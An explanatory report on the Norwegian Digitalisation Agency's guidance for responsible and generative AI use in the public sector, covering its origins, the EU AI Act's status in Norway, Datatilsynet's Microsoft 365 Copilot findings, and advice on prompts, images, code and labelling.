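# Digdir's guidance on responsible and generative AI use in Norway's public sector

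## What the guidance is and what authority it has

The Norwegian Digitalisation Agency (Digitaliseringsdirektoratet, or Digdir) is the government's main body for digitalising the public sector. Since 2023 it has published advice for state agencies and municipalities on how to develop and use artificial intelligence responsibly. Part of that advice covers generative AI tools such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, which produce text, images or code in response to an instruction. The advice is not binding. Digdir has revised it as the tools and people's habits changed, so a description of the guide from June 2023 may no longer be accurate.

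### Why Digdir wrote it

Norway's 2020 national AI strategy set out ethical principles for responsible use of AI. The principles are general, so caseworkers and developers have to work out much of the detail themselves. Public bodies have followed them unevenly, according to *Kunstig intelligens*, a report by Riksrevisjonen, the National Audit Office. The government is going to rewrite the strategy, Jørgenrud (2026) reported on 5 October 2026 in *Norges KI-strategi er fra 2020. Nå skal den skrives på nytt*.

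The agencies asked for something more practical. On 7 December 2022 Skate, a council in which the heads of large public bodies coordinate their digital work, set up a working group. Its members came from the tax administration, the welfare agency NAV, the police, the mapping authority, the Equality and Anti-Discrimination Ombud and several other bodies. They met six times in the spring of 2023 and discussed ten AI cases from their own organisations. Digdir's *KI strategiske problemstillinger og tiltak* (2023), a paper for Skate's meeting of 14 June, reported that several of the cases shared the same few problems. One was how to weigh privacy against other interests, because privacy law pushes a body to use as little personal data as possible, while a model may get better with more of it. The others were how to use AI in an open and explainable way, how to assess its risks, and what the coming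 EU AI Act would require. The group saw little point in each body tackling these problems alone.

The group wanted concrete guidelines. Digdir took up the request, but in the same paper it warned against concrete and detailed measures, because the field was global and moved fast and specifically Norwegian measures might have little effect. Large language models had already changed the field since December. The two positions were somewhat at odds, and Digdir responded by insisting that the guidelines be easy to update and support the coming EU rules. The guide would also be general, and public bodies would have to read it alongside the guidance for their own sector.

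### From a forum thread to a national portal

Digdir's generative AI advice began as a post on Datalandsbyen, a public web forum. Jens Andresen Osberg, a lawyer and technologist at Digdir, posted *Spesifikke retningslinjer for bruk av generativ kunstig intelligens i offentlig sektor* (2023) there on 6 June 2023 and asked readers for corrections and additions. One commenter wanted a separate point about employees, because a tool might log how they use it and profile them from the way they write. Osberg doubted that this problem was specific to generative AI. He replied that citizens' rights had to come first, and that the discussion about employees could continue while Digdir published a first version.

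Digdir publishes guidance unfinished and revises it as comments arrive, a method it calls "open beta". Osberg presented the method at a government seminar on 21 June 2023, in slides entitled *Veiledning for ansvarlig utvikling og bruk av kunstig intelligens i offentlig sektor*. He explained that Digdir depended on input, above all for the concrete advice, and that some of the advice had to be easy to change because the field moved so quickly. By 5 July, Digdir had moved the generative AI advice from the forum into the guide on its own website. This version, the published 2023 edition, was still an open beta and included several adjustments that Digdir credited to the commenters.

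The guidance is an open beta and relies on comments from users. In *Ansvarlig bruk av generativ KI* (2024), the slides from a seminar held by the digitalisation ministry (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet) on 20 March 2024, Osberg reports few responses in 2023 and some more in 2024, and says more would be welcome. Digdir was also sometimes slow to reply. When a user asked in the forum thread about labelling AI-generated text, Digdir began its answer by apologising for being very, very late.

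That late reply is also the best evidence of the later revision. In it, Digdir called the 2023 text the previous edition and explained that it had since dropped its advice on disclosing AI-generated code but kept its advice on labelling images. The reply is undated, but Digdir cited the AI Act's transparency rules as Article 50, a number they received only in the 2024 text, so it was writing in 2024 or later. *Guidance for the Responsible Use and Development of Artificial Intelligence*, a register at the Universidad de los Andes in Colombia, bases its summary of the guide on a Digdir text dated 20 January 2025, which may be the revised edition. Early 2025 is therefore a reasonable guess for the date of the revision.

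In June 2026 Karianne Tung, then minister of digitalisation, launched KI Norge ("KI" is Norwegian for AI), a national arena for responsible use of AI that serves private companies as well as public bodies. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's launch report, *Slik blir KI Norge*, Tung wanted to make it easier to start for organisations that would like to use AI but do not know whether the law allows it, do not know where to begin, or cannot afford consultants. Its director is Hans Christian Holte, who stepped down as head of NAV, an organisation of 22,000 employees, in the autumn of 2025. KI Norge is a unit of about a dozen people under Digdir, and Stenseng (2026) likened it to a start-up in *Hans Christian Holte om kunstig intelligens, Nav-exit og Norges digitale veivalg*.

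The unit provides guidance and a regulatory sandbox, where organisations can try out AI projects with help from the authorities. It also follows the technology closely and advises the government on AI policy. *Hva skal KI Norge kunne vise til om tre år, Micaelsen?* (Ruud, 2026), a critical opinion piece, discusses the NOK 45.1 million budget that the government has proposed for 2027. *Ser at flere sjefer ikke veit hva lovlig KI-bruk er* (Nag, 2026) reports that Holte, four months into the job, found that businesses were unsure how to introduce AI in the workplace.

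Digdir runs the KI Norge portal, which is a good starting point for a public body that wants the agency's current advice. Digdir's description of the site, *KI Norge*, lists articles, documented cases, a sandbox and step-by-step guides for public employees. It is uncertain whether those guides cover AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own. The categories of generative AI advice that Digdir set out in 2023 did not include agents. A user asked in the forum thread whether one should distinguish agents from AI in general, and whether rules aimed at agents would miss the underlying methods, but the thread contains no answer from Digdir.

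### The four parts of the guide

Osberg's seminar slides of June 2023 already divided the guide into four main elements. The fullest outline is in *Veiledning for ansvarlig utvikling og bruk av kunstig intelligens i offentlig sektor*, an undated set of slides by Alexandra Schultz, another Digdir lawyer.

The first part gives advice on responsible development and use of AI. It covers topics including accountability, equal treatment and digital inclusion, though Digdir does not present the list as complete. The advice differs by role, following the AI Act's distinction between providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them. For example, a municipality that buys a finished chatbot faces different issues from an agency that trains its own model.

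The second part covers transparency and explainability. Explainability is how far a body can tell a person why an AI system reached a given result. Schultz called this a main issue because a body needs that insight to judge whether its use of the system is lawful, and treated it as both a legal and a technical problem. The third part, on risk assessment, covers what risk means for AI and which standards are relevant, taking future regulation into account.

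The fourth part covers generative AI and has grown since June 2023, when it consisted of general advice plus advice on text, images and code. Schultz's slides add a fifth type, on fine-tuning foundation models, which means training a large general-purpose model further on one's own material. Schultz also said the next changes would be to the treatment of "enterprise" versions of the tools and to risk assessments. Digdir also wanted to make the advice more concrete and to say more about intellectual property and the effects on society.

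Uniandes classifies the guide as a whole as covering every stage of an AI system's life from planning to evaluation, but not the final stage, when a public body stops using the system.

### Advice, and the laws beneath it

Uniandes lists the guide as in force and not mandatory. A public body that ignores it breaks no law merely by doing so. The laws that do bind public bodies are mostly older and more general, and few of their drafters had AI in mind. At the March 2024 seminar Osberg named the main ones:

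- the Constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights
- the Public Administration Act, which governs how authorities handle cases and make decisions
- the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, which also applies in Norway
- the Equality and Anti-Discrimination Act
- the Copyright Act

At the same seminar, Line Coll, director of the Norwegian Data Protection Authority (Datatilsynet), added the Penal Code, marketing law and the laws of each sector.

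Schultz gave an example of what a guide can add to the many laws that already apply. Section 25 of the Public Administration Act deals with the reasons an authority must give for a decision, and Article 15 of the GDPR with a person's right to information about the use of their data. Schultz interpreted these as calling for information that lets the person either accept the decision or challenge it. That interpretation already goes a step beyond the wording of the law, but a developer would still not know which technical method to use to explain the model. No statute specifies the method, so guidance can at least try to help developers choose one.

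Schultz described guidance as fast, flexible and concrete, but limited because it must stay within the existing rules and has less authority than they do. Schultz also listed "risk" as a limitation, presumably because an agency that commits itself to one reading of the law may turn out to be wrong.

Osberg was more willing to take that risk. In 2024 he argued that Norway already had more than enough to do in applying its existing rules, which were often vague about what requirements such as using AI "fairly" meant in practice. Somebody in the public sector, he said, had to dare to hold an opinion. He had made a related point on Datalandsbyen in July 2023, arguing that public bodies would be more likely to comply with the law if the guide was useful in their daily work. That is plausible, but it makes the guide's influence depend heavily on the quality of its advice, since nothing else obliges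 a busy municipality to read it.

Digdir wanted the guide to be everyone's starting point. Osberg advised bodies that were thinking of writing their own guidelines to avoid duplicating the work, start with Digdir's text and adapt it to their organisation or sector.

### Why Digdir did not recommend a ban

Schultz dismissed a total ban on generative AI as a *bjørnetjeneste* (literally "a bear's service"), the Norwegian word for well-meant help that does harm. A public body might impose such a ban on its staff because it worries about leaks and errors.

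The slides contain only that one word, but Osberg gave something like the full argument in a talk in March 2024. He said that people like to discuss the risks of AI, but that the task is always to balance risks against gains. He also said that people accept a risk in work done without AI, then call the same risk unacceptable once AI is involved. He had made the same point to the commenter who worried about employees' data, asking whether we are equally sceptical of translation tools. He recommended "responsible exploration", in which a body tries the tools, within the guide and on enterprise licences, to learn what they can and cannot do in its own work.

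This is a persuasive argument against a blanket ban. The appeal to consistency is weaker for particular uses, because the risks can differ with and without AI. In its June 2023 draft, Digdir told users to assume that the company behind a tool would receive and store whatever they typed and use it to train its model. A caseworker who summarises a letter by hand does not take that risk. Digdir responded by restricting what users may enter, while still allowing them to use the tools.

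### Where the EU AI Act stands in Norway

The AI Act will turn some of this advice into law, but it has not done so yet. The EU adopted the Act in 2024 and is phasing it in until August 2028. The Act sorts AI systems by risk, from prohibited uses, through high-risk uses in areas such as health, education and recruitment, to tools such as spell-checkers, which have no specific requirements. Norway is outside the EU but takes part in the single market through the European Economic Area (EEA), so the Act has to be incorporated into the EEA Agreement and Norway needs its own statute.

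The government sent a draft statute out for consultation in summer 2025 and planned for it to take effect from late summer 2026. Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026) reported on 2 August that the plan had been delayed. Tung hoped to put a bill before parliament in spring 2027, but that depended on negotiations with the EU.

Meanwhile, the EU had amended the Act and postponed some of its requirements. On 30 October 2026 the Norwegian government, with Torgeir Micaelsen now the responsible minister, opened a consultation on those amendments. Teige (2026) pointed out in *Europe's AI Delay Reaches Norway* that the consultation does not change any Norwegian rules. The ministry wrote in its consultation paper that the EU's delay arose because technical standards, compliance guidance and national supervision were taking longer than expected.

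Tung stressed that the wait did not leave AI unregulated, since privacy law, the Penal Code and the Copyright Act still apply to it. But Norway lacks some of the AI-specific rules that the EU has. Since 2 August 2026, organisations in the EU have had to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, and to label deepfakes and some AI-generated text. Norwegian companies have these duties only if their systems are for use in the EU. In its June 2023 draft, Digdir advised public bodies to make sure citizens understood when they were dealing with AI, and to tell people when an image was AI-generated, but this is still not a legal requirement in Norway.

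## Deciding whether to adopt a tool: risk, privacy and explanation

### Assessing the risks

Osberg's first piece of general advice in the June 2023 draft was that a public body must carry out a thorough risk assessment before it starts using a generative AI tool. He listed four things to consider: misuse, misinformation, data leaks and the effect on the organisation. That effect can be a problem even when the tool works as intended. For example, caseworkers who rely on summaries may stop reading the letters people send them.

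Osberg did not explain in the draft how to carry out the assessment, which Digdir covers in the guide's separate part on risk. A public body can build on existing work, because it should already be assessing the security of its other systems. Under the eGovernment Regulation (eForvaltningsforskriften), public bodies must have internal control of their information security, and Difi's *Internkontroll i praksis* is a guide to doing this. Difi, which became part of Digdir in 2020, based this guide on ISO/IEC 27001, an international information security standard, and drew heavily on ISO 31000, a general risk management standard. Digdir also has a model list of security tasks, which bodies can reuse if they check and adapt it themselves. One task is to assess risk when buying or developing a system, which would include an AI tool.

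Neither of those ISO standards deals specifically with AI, but Standard Norge's newer *NS-EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024) does. It is the Norwegian edition of international guidance on managing AI risks, for organisations that use or develop AI systems. Schultz's outline of the risk part mentions standards but does not name any, so it is unclear whether Digdir recommends this one. According to KI Norge's *Artificial Intelligence for Norwegian Public Sector*, which describes the current portal, the portal's practical guidance is in line with the AI Act's requirements.

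### Training the staff

Osberg's second piece of advice was sensible but very general: users should have enough training to use the tools responsibly and effectively, and should know the risks and what good practice looks like.

Datatilsynet has given more specific advice on Microsoft 365 Copilot. In a 2024 regulatory sandbox project, it worked with NTNU, a large university in Trondheim, to find out what privacy law requires of a public body that wants to use the tool. Its final report, *Copilot med personvernbriller på* (2024), warns that Copilot's fluent Norwegian could make it seem human, and that users may struggle to see which information an answer draws on and what it leaves out. Users also need to know how to write a prompt, partly because a well-worded one can limit how much personal data Copilot brings in.

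Datatilsynet advised against using generative AI where the answer has to be right and the user lacks the knowledge or time to check it. A public body can train staff to check answers, but that will not help much if their workload leaves no time for it.

### What users may not put in a prompt

The strictest rule in the June 2023 draft concerns prompts. Digdir told users not to enter five kinds of information:

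- personal data
- information under a duty of confidentiality
- classified information
- information that others hold rights to, such as copyrighted text
- security-sensitive information

The reason was the assumption that the supplier would store the prompt and use it to train its model. Osberg added that the company's terms and privacy statement might explain more precisely what happens to the information.

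The one exception is that a user may enter the information if the body has a sufficient legal basis for processing it for this purpose. For example, a legal basis for using a family's medical details to decide on their application for support does not necessarily allow a municipality to send those details to an AI company for a summary.

The exception fits personal data best, since legal basis is a central concept in privacy law. For the other four kinds, a public body would also have to check other rules. With copyrighted text, for example, it would need the rights holder's permission or an applicable exception in the Copyright Act.

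Later in the forum thread, Osberg came to doubt that a public body could prevent its employees from pasting copyrighted text into ChatGPT. He proposed that Digdir concentrate instead on how bodies use the output. That is a reasonable approach to copyright, where much of the harm comes from publishing a copy. It would not work for confidential information, because the harm may be done as soon as an employee enters the text.

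### How business versions change the assumption

Digdir's assumption is fair for free tools. The Danish digitalisation agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, similarly warns in its *Guide til offentlige myndigheder om brug af generativ kunstig intelligens* that suppliers of free tools often have the right to reuse prompts, answers and metadata, including for training. But a public body that pays for a business version gets a contract, which may rule out such reuse. This is presumably why Schultz listed "Enterprise" among the coming changes to the guide.

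At the digitalisation ministry's seminar in March 2024, Line Coll of Datatilsynet recommended that public bodies distinguish between private and business users in their internal guidelines. They should also read the contract terms and find out whether the supplier trains its model on their data and whether they can opt out.

If the supplier promises not to train on prompts, the information is less likely to turn up in someone else's answer, but the supplier still receives the prompt and may store it. The public body is therefore still processing personal data and needs a legal basis. A business licence makes Digdir's exception easier to meet, but the body still has to meet it.

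Another option is to keep the data in-house. At the same seminar, DFØ, the state's agency for public and financial management, presented a project to preserve its advisers' expertise in a language model. The agency had about 13,000 legal questions and answers on the state's role as an employer. It considered the subject too specialised for services such as ChatGPT and wanted to handle its own data responsibly. It therefore planned to run a model on its own infrastructure, which few small municipalities could do.

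### Microsoft 365 Copilot as a test case

The NTNU project is a detailed example of a public body applying privacy law to a business tool. The resulting advice is from Datatilsynet, not Digdir.

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. It is a different product from the chatbot that Microsoft also calls Copilot, formerly Bing Chat. When a user writes a prompt, Microsoft 365 Copilot searches the emails, chats, calendar entries and documents that the user can open, and uses what it finds to make its answer more relevant. A public body can also let it search the web, in which case a confidential question may be sent to an open search engine.

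This is a problem for Digdir's 2023 rule, which covers what a person enters. An employee can follow the rule, type a harmless request, and still trigger a search through colleagues' personal data.

Copilot gives users no new access rights, but it quickly finds information that they did not know they could open. Datatilsynet therefore stressed "order in your own house", meaning that a body knows what information it holds and who can open it. It illustrated this risk with an incident at the University of Oslo, which had left job applicants' CVs and the hiring committee's assessments open to all staff. The university argued that the risk was lower because employees would have had to search for the files or come across them by chance. Datatilsynet accepted that such arguments usually carry some weight, but not at an organisation that uses Copilot. It added that this kind of mistake is very common.

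#### One task at a time

NTNU had tried to assess Copilot as a whole, but found it hard to define a clear purpose for the tool. It concluded that its legal basis for "M365 Copilot in operation" was legitimate interests, a ground in the GDPR that requires an organisation to weigh its own interests against those of the people concerned. Datatilsynet disagreed with this approach because Copilot is a means of processing data that an organisation can use for many purposes, each of which needs its own legal basis.

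The body should instead choose a task and describe everything that happens to personal data between the prompt and the answer. Then it should compare this with how it does the task today. Datatilsynet worked through three examples:

| Task | Without Copilot | What Copilot may add |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering material for a policy study | Perhaps no personal data | Details about the user and others from emails, chats and documents |
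| Writing minutes of an internal meeting | Names, roles and a summary of what people said | A recording and transcript, including voices and ways of speaking |
| Checking whether an application to a master's programme is complete | The applicant's email | Details from other sources, such as replies to earlier applicants |

The policy study is the most surprising of the three because a task that involved no personal data can become a new kind of personal data processing.

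Next, the public body has to find a legal basis. It cannot rely on legitimate interests when carrying out its tasks as a public authority. Consent is seldom valid, because citizens and employees depend on the body and may not feel free to refuse. People can also consent only on their own behalf, and Copilot may bring in data about several others. In many cases, this leaves Article 6(1)(e) of the GDPR, which covers processing necessary for a task in the public interest.

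The body must then decide whether the processing is "necessary". Datatilsynet suggested asking how much better the body would achieve its purpose with Copilot, whether it could reasonably do as well in another way, and how much more the new processing would intrude on people's privacy. It accepted that efficiency can sometimes count as part of the purpose. But if the processing is still not necessary after the body has taken measures to reduce the risk, the body cannot use Copilot for that task.

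The body will also normally need a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a written analysis that the GDPR requires when processing is likely to pose a high risk to people. The DPIA must cover privacy and other rights, such as freedom of expression and non-discrimination. Datatilsynet found that NTNU's overall assessment did not meet the legal requirements because it did not look at specific processing for specific purposes. One DPIA can cover several similar tasks. The body must finish it before using the tool and keep it up to date. Microsoft changes the product often, and NTNU recommended having an exit plan in case a change made its use unlawful.

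#### What Datatilsynet concluded

Datatilsynet concluded that Norwegian organisations can use Microsoft 365 Copilot, "but not for everyone and not for everything". It recommended small, controlled steps, with selected roles and suitable tasks. It considered personnel management especially risky, and advised bodies to think carefully about, or avoid, tasks involving sensitive data such as health information. It also suggested looking at narrower tools first, such as a transcription program or a chatbot that uses only a checked set of internal documents. NTNU chose to start with selected roles rather than give Copilot to the whole university.

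Digdir and Datatilsynet give compatible advice with different emphases. In March 2024, Osberg told public bodies to explore the tools using enterprise licences. Datatilsynet's report, eight months later, makes clear that a licence is only a first step and that much of the legal work comes before any trial with real personal data. This is a lot of work for a body that uses personal data in hundreds of ways. Datatilsynet acknowledged that it would be hard both for large organisations with many systems and for small ones without the expertise.

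Datatilsynet's project also did not assess cloud services in general, transfers of data to countries outside the EEA, or Microsoft's role under the GDPR. It assumed that bodies had already dealt with these questions when they adopted Microsoft 365. Datatilsynet described the report as a first step because it knew of no other data protection authority that had examined Copilot. It treats the text on its website as its current advice wherever that text differs from the November 2024 PDF, which is the first version, so a body deciding now should read the web version.

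### The employees' own data

Most of this advice protects the people whose data a public body holds. In 2023, a commenter on Datalandsbyen wanted Digdir to add an early checkpoint for employees too, and mentioned profiling, login details and security logs. The commenter accepted that a general risk assessment might cover this, but thought the employer's responsibility was important enough to address separately, if only with a reminder where the ordinary GDPR assessment was enough.

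Osberg replied that, as he understood it, a language model cannot analyse its user and processes only the structure of the language in the prompt. Any monitoring would come from the interface around the model, as it might with any other online service. He therefore saw no need for guidelines on generative AI to cover the matter, but thought Digdir should address it if he was wrong.

The Copilot project provides considerable support for the commenter's view. Copilot logs every interaction, and NTNU's administrators could search the logs. NTNU could not establish whether Copilot also built profiles of its users, so it assumed this was very likely. A Norwegian regulation, e-postforskriften, forbids employers from monitoring how employees use electronic equipment, except to run the network or to detect or investigate security breaches. Datatilsynet thought it likely that the ban could apply to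 Copilot's log, though the log seemed to be mainly for maintaining the quality of the service, so the exception for running the network might cover it.

Osberg was right that the logging is a feature of the product rather than of the language model. But an employer adopts the whole product, and a year's log of everything an employee asks an assistant can reveal far more than a translation tool's log, so a reminder would have been useful.

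### Tools that deal with citizens

Digdir wanted extra care when a tool communicates directly with the public. An employee can check an answer before using it, but a citizen may act on a wrong answer from a municipal chatbot and miss a deadline.

The forum draft originally had separate points on public bodies saying who they are and on always running a pilot. Osberg later merged these into one point on dealings with citizens. Under it, public bodies should carry out particularly thorough risk and legal assessments, always run a pilot, and give clear information so that citizens understand they are dealing with AI. He advised extra care because generative AI was at an early stage.

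Osberg did not describe what a pilot should test, and the answer will vary with the tool. In one of the sandbox projects that Coll presented at the ministry's seminar, the Norwegian Directorate of Health wanted to explore whether generative AI could make health information easier to understand for different groups, especially children and young people. A pilot for such a tool would need to find out whether a simplified text is still medically correct and whether a child understands it as intended. A much simpler trial would be enough for a chatbot that gives opening hours.

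The advice to tell citizens about the AI anticipated Article 50 of the AI Act, which does not yet bind Norwegian public bodies.

### Giving reasons for a decision

A body that uses AI to help decide a case must still be able to justify the decision. Under section 25 of the Public Administration Act, it must state the rules and facts behind the decision and should mention the main considerations in any discretionary judgement. Article 15 of the GDPR gives people access to their own data and, for certain automated decisions, to meaningful information about the logic involved.

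Schultz's practical test is that people should be able to accept the decision or challenge it. A developer still has to ask which explainable AI (XAI) method to use. XAI is a family of techniques for showing why a model gave a particular result.

The question is difficult because the legal test concerns what a person can do with an explanation, while the techniques describe how a model behaves. Suppose a model marks benefit applications as doubtful, and a caseworker rejects one of them. One common technique ranks the inputs by how much each contributed to the result, and might show that income mattered most and home address second. The applicant could then object to the use of the address, but would not learn which condition for the benefit they had failed to meet. Another technique finds a small change that would have led to a different result, such as a slightly lower income. This is easier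 to understand, but it may leave out the address, which is the applicant's best ground for complaint.

Schultz's test can help somewhat in choosing, since a developer could show applicants both explanations and see which makes it clearer what to contest. But the test does not determine how accurate or complete an explanation has to be, and neither technique links the result to the rules, so the caseworker still has to do that.

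A language model that drafts the decision letter raises a different problem, because it can write a convincing justification that has little to do with how the decision was made. A caseworker who has assessed the case independently will notice this and correct the letter. But a caseworker who has followed the model's suggestion may have no other reasons to offer, and the applicant would then be arguing against reasons that did not decide the case.

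## Using generative AI for text, images and code

In the June 2023 draft, Digdir gave separate advice on text, images and code, and gave reasons for most of it. Those reasons are useful today because the tools have changed and some of the advice no longer fits them.

### Text: good and risky uses

Public employees spend a lot of time working with text, and large language models are especially good at this. Osberg therefore encouraged employees to use them to shorten or summarise existing text or turn it into bullet points, as long as the text contained none of the sensitive information that Digdir bars from prompts.

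Osberg was much more cautious about using a model to look things up. A language model learns the structure of language from vast amounts of text and picks up facts along the way. He called those facts "a bonus", since developers had not optimised the models for precise factual answers. Several models also had no information from after their training. A model might therefore summarise a regulation well when an employee pastes it in, but misstate it when answering without the text. Pasting in the regulation also gives the employee a source to check the answer against.

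Osberg later added that a model and its interface reflect the values of their developers, which may differ from Norwegian values. For example, a question about how a school should discipline a pupil might get an answer that suits an American school better. An individual employee can do little about this except stay alert to it. Osberg returned to the subject at the March 2024 seminar of Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, asking whether Norway had enough data to make language models good at Norwegian language and values.

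Finally, Osberg recommended tools that can spot plagiarism, such as the editor function in some word processors. He also told employees always to read through the text and check its quality, because the employee, as the sender, has to answer for the content. Reading is the more important check, since a plagiarism tool detects copied wording, not factual errors such as a wrong deadline.

### An example: putting a letter into plain language

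Osberg's example of a good use was pasting in a hard-to-read text and asking for a plain-language version. Suppose a municipal caseworker wants to do this with a letter rejecting an application for housing support. The letter states the applicant's income, mentions an illness, explains the rules and says the applicant can appeal within three weeks of receiving it.

The caseworker first has to remove the personal and confidential information, including the name, address, national identity number, case number, income and illness. Replacing these details with placeholders such as "[income]" keeps the sentences intact. Even without the name, a rare illness and the number of children may identify a family in a small municipality. If the letter makes no sense without such details, the caseworker can paste in only the paragraphs that explain the rules, or use a tool for which the municipality has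 a legal basis.

Digdir did not prescribe a prompt, but it would be sensible to instruct the model to keep every condition, deadline and legal reference, and to add nothing.

The caseworker then compares the new version with the original, sentence by sentence. Errors are often small and make the letter read better. For example, the model might shorten the deadline to "within three weeks", leaving the applicant to guess when the period starts. It might turn "the municipality may reconsider the case if your income falls" into a promise, or drop a complicated exception. A plagiarism check adds little, since the source is the municipality's own letter. Finally, the caseworker puts the personal details back by hand and checks that they belong to the right applicant.

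Digdir advises that the caseworker is responsible for the result, but the municipality is responsible too. It is the tool's deployer under the AI Act, and according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), employees who act under a deployer's instructions are not separate deployers. A municipality that gives its caseworkers a chatbot but no time to check the answers cannot reasonably leave all the responsibility with them.

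Digdir's revised guidance has no general rule on disclosing the use of AI in text, so a municipality can decide whether its caseworkers must tell applicants that a chatbot helped. Article 50 of the AI Act would not require disclosure here either, even once it applies in Norway. Its duty to disclose AI-generated text covers text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, and the European Commission does not count professional correspondence between individuals as published.

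The municipality might, however, have to label the new text if it put it on its website as a general explanation of housing support, because public services are a matter of public interest. It would be exempt if someone with relevant knowledge had reviewed the substance and a person or organisation held editorial responsibility. A spelling check would not count as a review, and the exemption would no longer apply if someone used AI to make substantive changes after the review.

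A label on a single letter that the caseworker has checked properly probably wouldn't help the applicant much. The name and phone number of someone who can answer questions would be more useful.

### Images

Several image tools accept both a written prompt and an existing picture, which the tool can vary. Osberg considered text less problematic, because copyright does not usually protect a short prompt. He told users to assume that copyright does protect a picture unless it was openly available. As worded, that exception is too broad, because most photographs on the web can be viewed by anyone but are still protected by copyright. Checking for an open licence would be safer.

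A public body that uploads a picture needs the right to send it to the AI provider's servers, where the provider may store it or train a model on it, and the right to adapt it. A municipality that has bought a photograph for its website may have neither right, because its licence may cover only publication of the original.

The rights to the generated picture were unsettled. Osberg noted that all art builds to some extent on earlier art, so people should be free to make something new from what inspired them. But a new picture can borrow so much that its maker is freeloading on the original artist. Large lawsuits were under way, and his only advice to public bodies was to be aware of the uncertainty.

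Digdir also wanted public bodies to tell people when an image was AI-generated, especially if it was realistic. People may believe what a realistic image shows, so it can cause alarm or manipulate opinion. *Generativ kunstig intelligens og ytringsfrihet* (2023), a report from Teknologirådet, the Norwegian Board of Technology, is an example of open labelling. In a note inside, the board names Midjourney as the image tool used for the cover and explains that it wanted to show how powerful such tools are.

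For accessibility, an image on a website needs alt text, a short description that a screen reader can read aloud to a blind user. Osberg suggested the prompt as a good starting point, which saves time, but the generated image may not match the prompt. If someone asks for five children in a playground and gets four, the alt text should describe four.

### The copyright dispute on the forum

The image advice drew the most detailed disagreement on Datalandsbyen. One user, who had made about 12,000 images in Midjourney, thought Digdir had misunderstood how such services work. The user argued that an uploaded picture only gives the model more visual material to classify, and that the service is meant to create new images rather than copies. The user cited section 6 of the Copyright Act, under which copyright does not prevent people from using existing works to create new, independent ones.

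Osberg accepted that Digdir's reference to the Act might not be quite right, but still thought the original artist might have an interest worth protecting. The company would presumably use the uploaded picture for training and so profit from it. He compared this to a person with a photographic memory who visits an exhibition and then makes money from variations on the pictures. The comparison helps explain the profit, but it leaves out the fact that the user of an image tool sends the company a copy of the picture.

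A second commenter, who knew the law well, distinguished two situations that the first had treated as one. Under the first paragraph of section 6, someone who adapts a protected work may hold copyright in the adaptation, but still needs the original author's consent to use it. The second paragraph removes that requirement only for works that are new and independent. It was also uncertain whether an AI-generated picture could count as an adaptation or as a new work, because a machine had done the creative work. The Marketing Act also forbids unfair practices between businesses, which can include freeloading on someone else's effort. The commenter advised caution with protected material unless the author had agreed.

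By then, someone had suggested to Digdir through another channel that it focus on the output. Osberg agreed, partly because he doubted that an organisation could control what its employees pasted in. He added that the big disputes over training concerned foreign technology companies, while Norwegian organisations mostly had to decide what to do with the results. Rules for using the output would also resemble those for work without AI, where employees may read and draw inspiration from protected material as long as they do not plagiarise it.

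Osberg thought the second commenter's view was compatible with this, since it was the use of an adaptation that might require consent. That is only partly right, because the commenter also said it was unsettled whether using protected material as input infringed the author's rights. A public body should still check its rights before uploading a photographer's picture.

### Code

Some coding tools are built into the editor where developers write code. Osberg warned that these could read the code continuously, so they required more attention than ChatGPT, where the user decides when to send something. For developers, the rule on sensitive information therefore also covers API keys, which are secret codes that let one program use another, and other security information. Even if a developer never types a key into a prompt, an assistant in the editor can read it from an open file.

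Osberg also advised developers to choose their model deliberately, because models differed greatly in how well they wrote code. Developers submitting code for a colleague to review should state that they had used AI and which model, so that the reviewer would pay closer attention. Employers should provide routines and training.

He cited research from Stanford to support the advice on training. Developers who used an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. Those who used the assistant critically wrote code with fewer vulnerabilities. The experiment, by Perry and colleagues, had 47 participants and used a 2022 version of OpenAI's Codex model, so it is not good evidence about today's tools.

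Later findings are mixed. In *Lost at C* (2023), Sandoval and colleagues asked 58 students to write a program in C and found that those with an AI assistant introduced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than the others. For its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*, the security company Veracode tested more than 100 models and found security flaws in 45% of the code samples, with no clear improvement in newer models. The results are hard to compare because Sandoval's group studied people working with an assistant, while Veracode tested code that no developer had corrected. Both studies predate the coding agents of late 2026. The advice to review the code carefully does not depend on these figures.

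### Why Digdir changed its advice on labelling

Digdir explained its later position in the forum thread when replying to a user whose workplace was discussing AI for web pages and news items.

| Output | June 2023 draft | Later revision | Article 50, as the European Commission reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | No general rule | No general rule | Label published text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone has editorial responsibility |
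| Images | Tell people, especially if the image is realistic | Kept | Label deepfakes |
| Code | Tell the reviewer, and name the model | Dropped | No marking of source code |

Digdir doubted that a general rule on disclosing AI use in text would have any value. It expected that people would soon use AI for at least part of more and more text, and said that the need for openness varied with the context. It noted that media organisations had their own rules, and thought that some public bodies would need to disclose AI use in some situations. Digdir itself labelled a transcript of a conversation about AI in the public sector as AI-generated in the heading, which helps readers because they can then expect misheard words.

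For code, Digdir explained that AI tools were fairly new in 2023 but had since become very common, and that it was uncertain how much users gained from knowing that AI was used. The advice was originally meant to alert reviewers, and this explanation does not quite address that purpose. But once most submissions involve AI, the label no longer helps reviewers decide which ones need extra attention. NTNU still tells its staff to disclose AI-generated text, images and code.

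Digdir kept the labelling advice for images because nobody should be misled by content from a public authority. People may trust a picture of a flooded road more when it comes from their municipality. Digdir accepted that others might reuse an image without its label, but still thought labelling worthwhile.

Some organisations go further than Digdir. *Guidelines for the use of generative AI in communication*, from the Norwegian Tax Administration (Skatteetaten), require a note at the start of any text that is largely AI-generated, and a label whenever there is doubt. They also forbid AI images that people could mistake for photographs. The public broadcaster NRK has a similar ban, to protect the credibility of journalistic photography, but allows labelled illustrations.

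#### Detectors and watermarks

A label depends on people being honest and on later users keeping it. Digdir therefore discussed two technical alternatives, and found problems with both.

Digdir pointed out that detectors, which are models trained to recognise AI-generated material, make mistakes and can affect some groups unfairly. For example, a detector may wrongly classify the work of people writing in a second language as AI-generated because their vocabulary is simpler. Developers also have to keep updating detectors as the generators change, and there are ways to evade detection.

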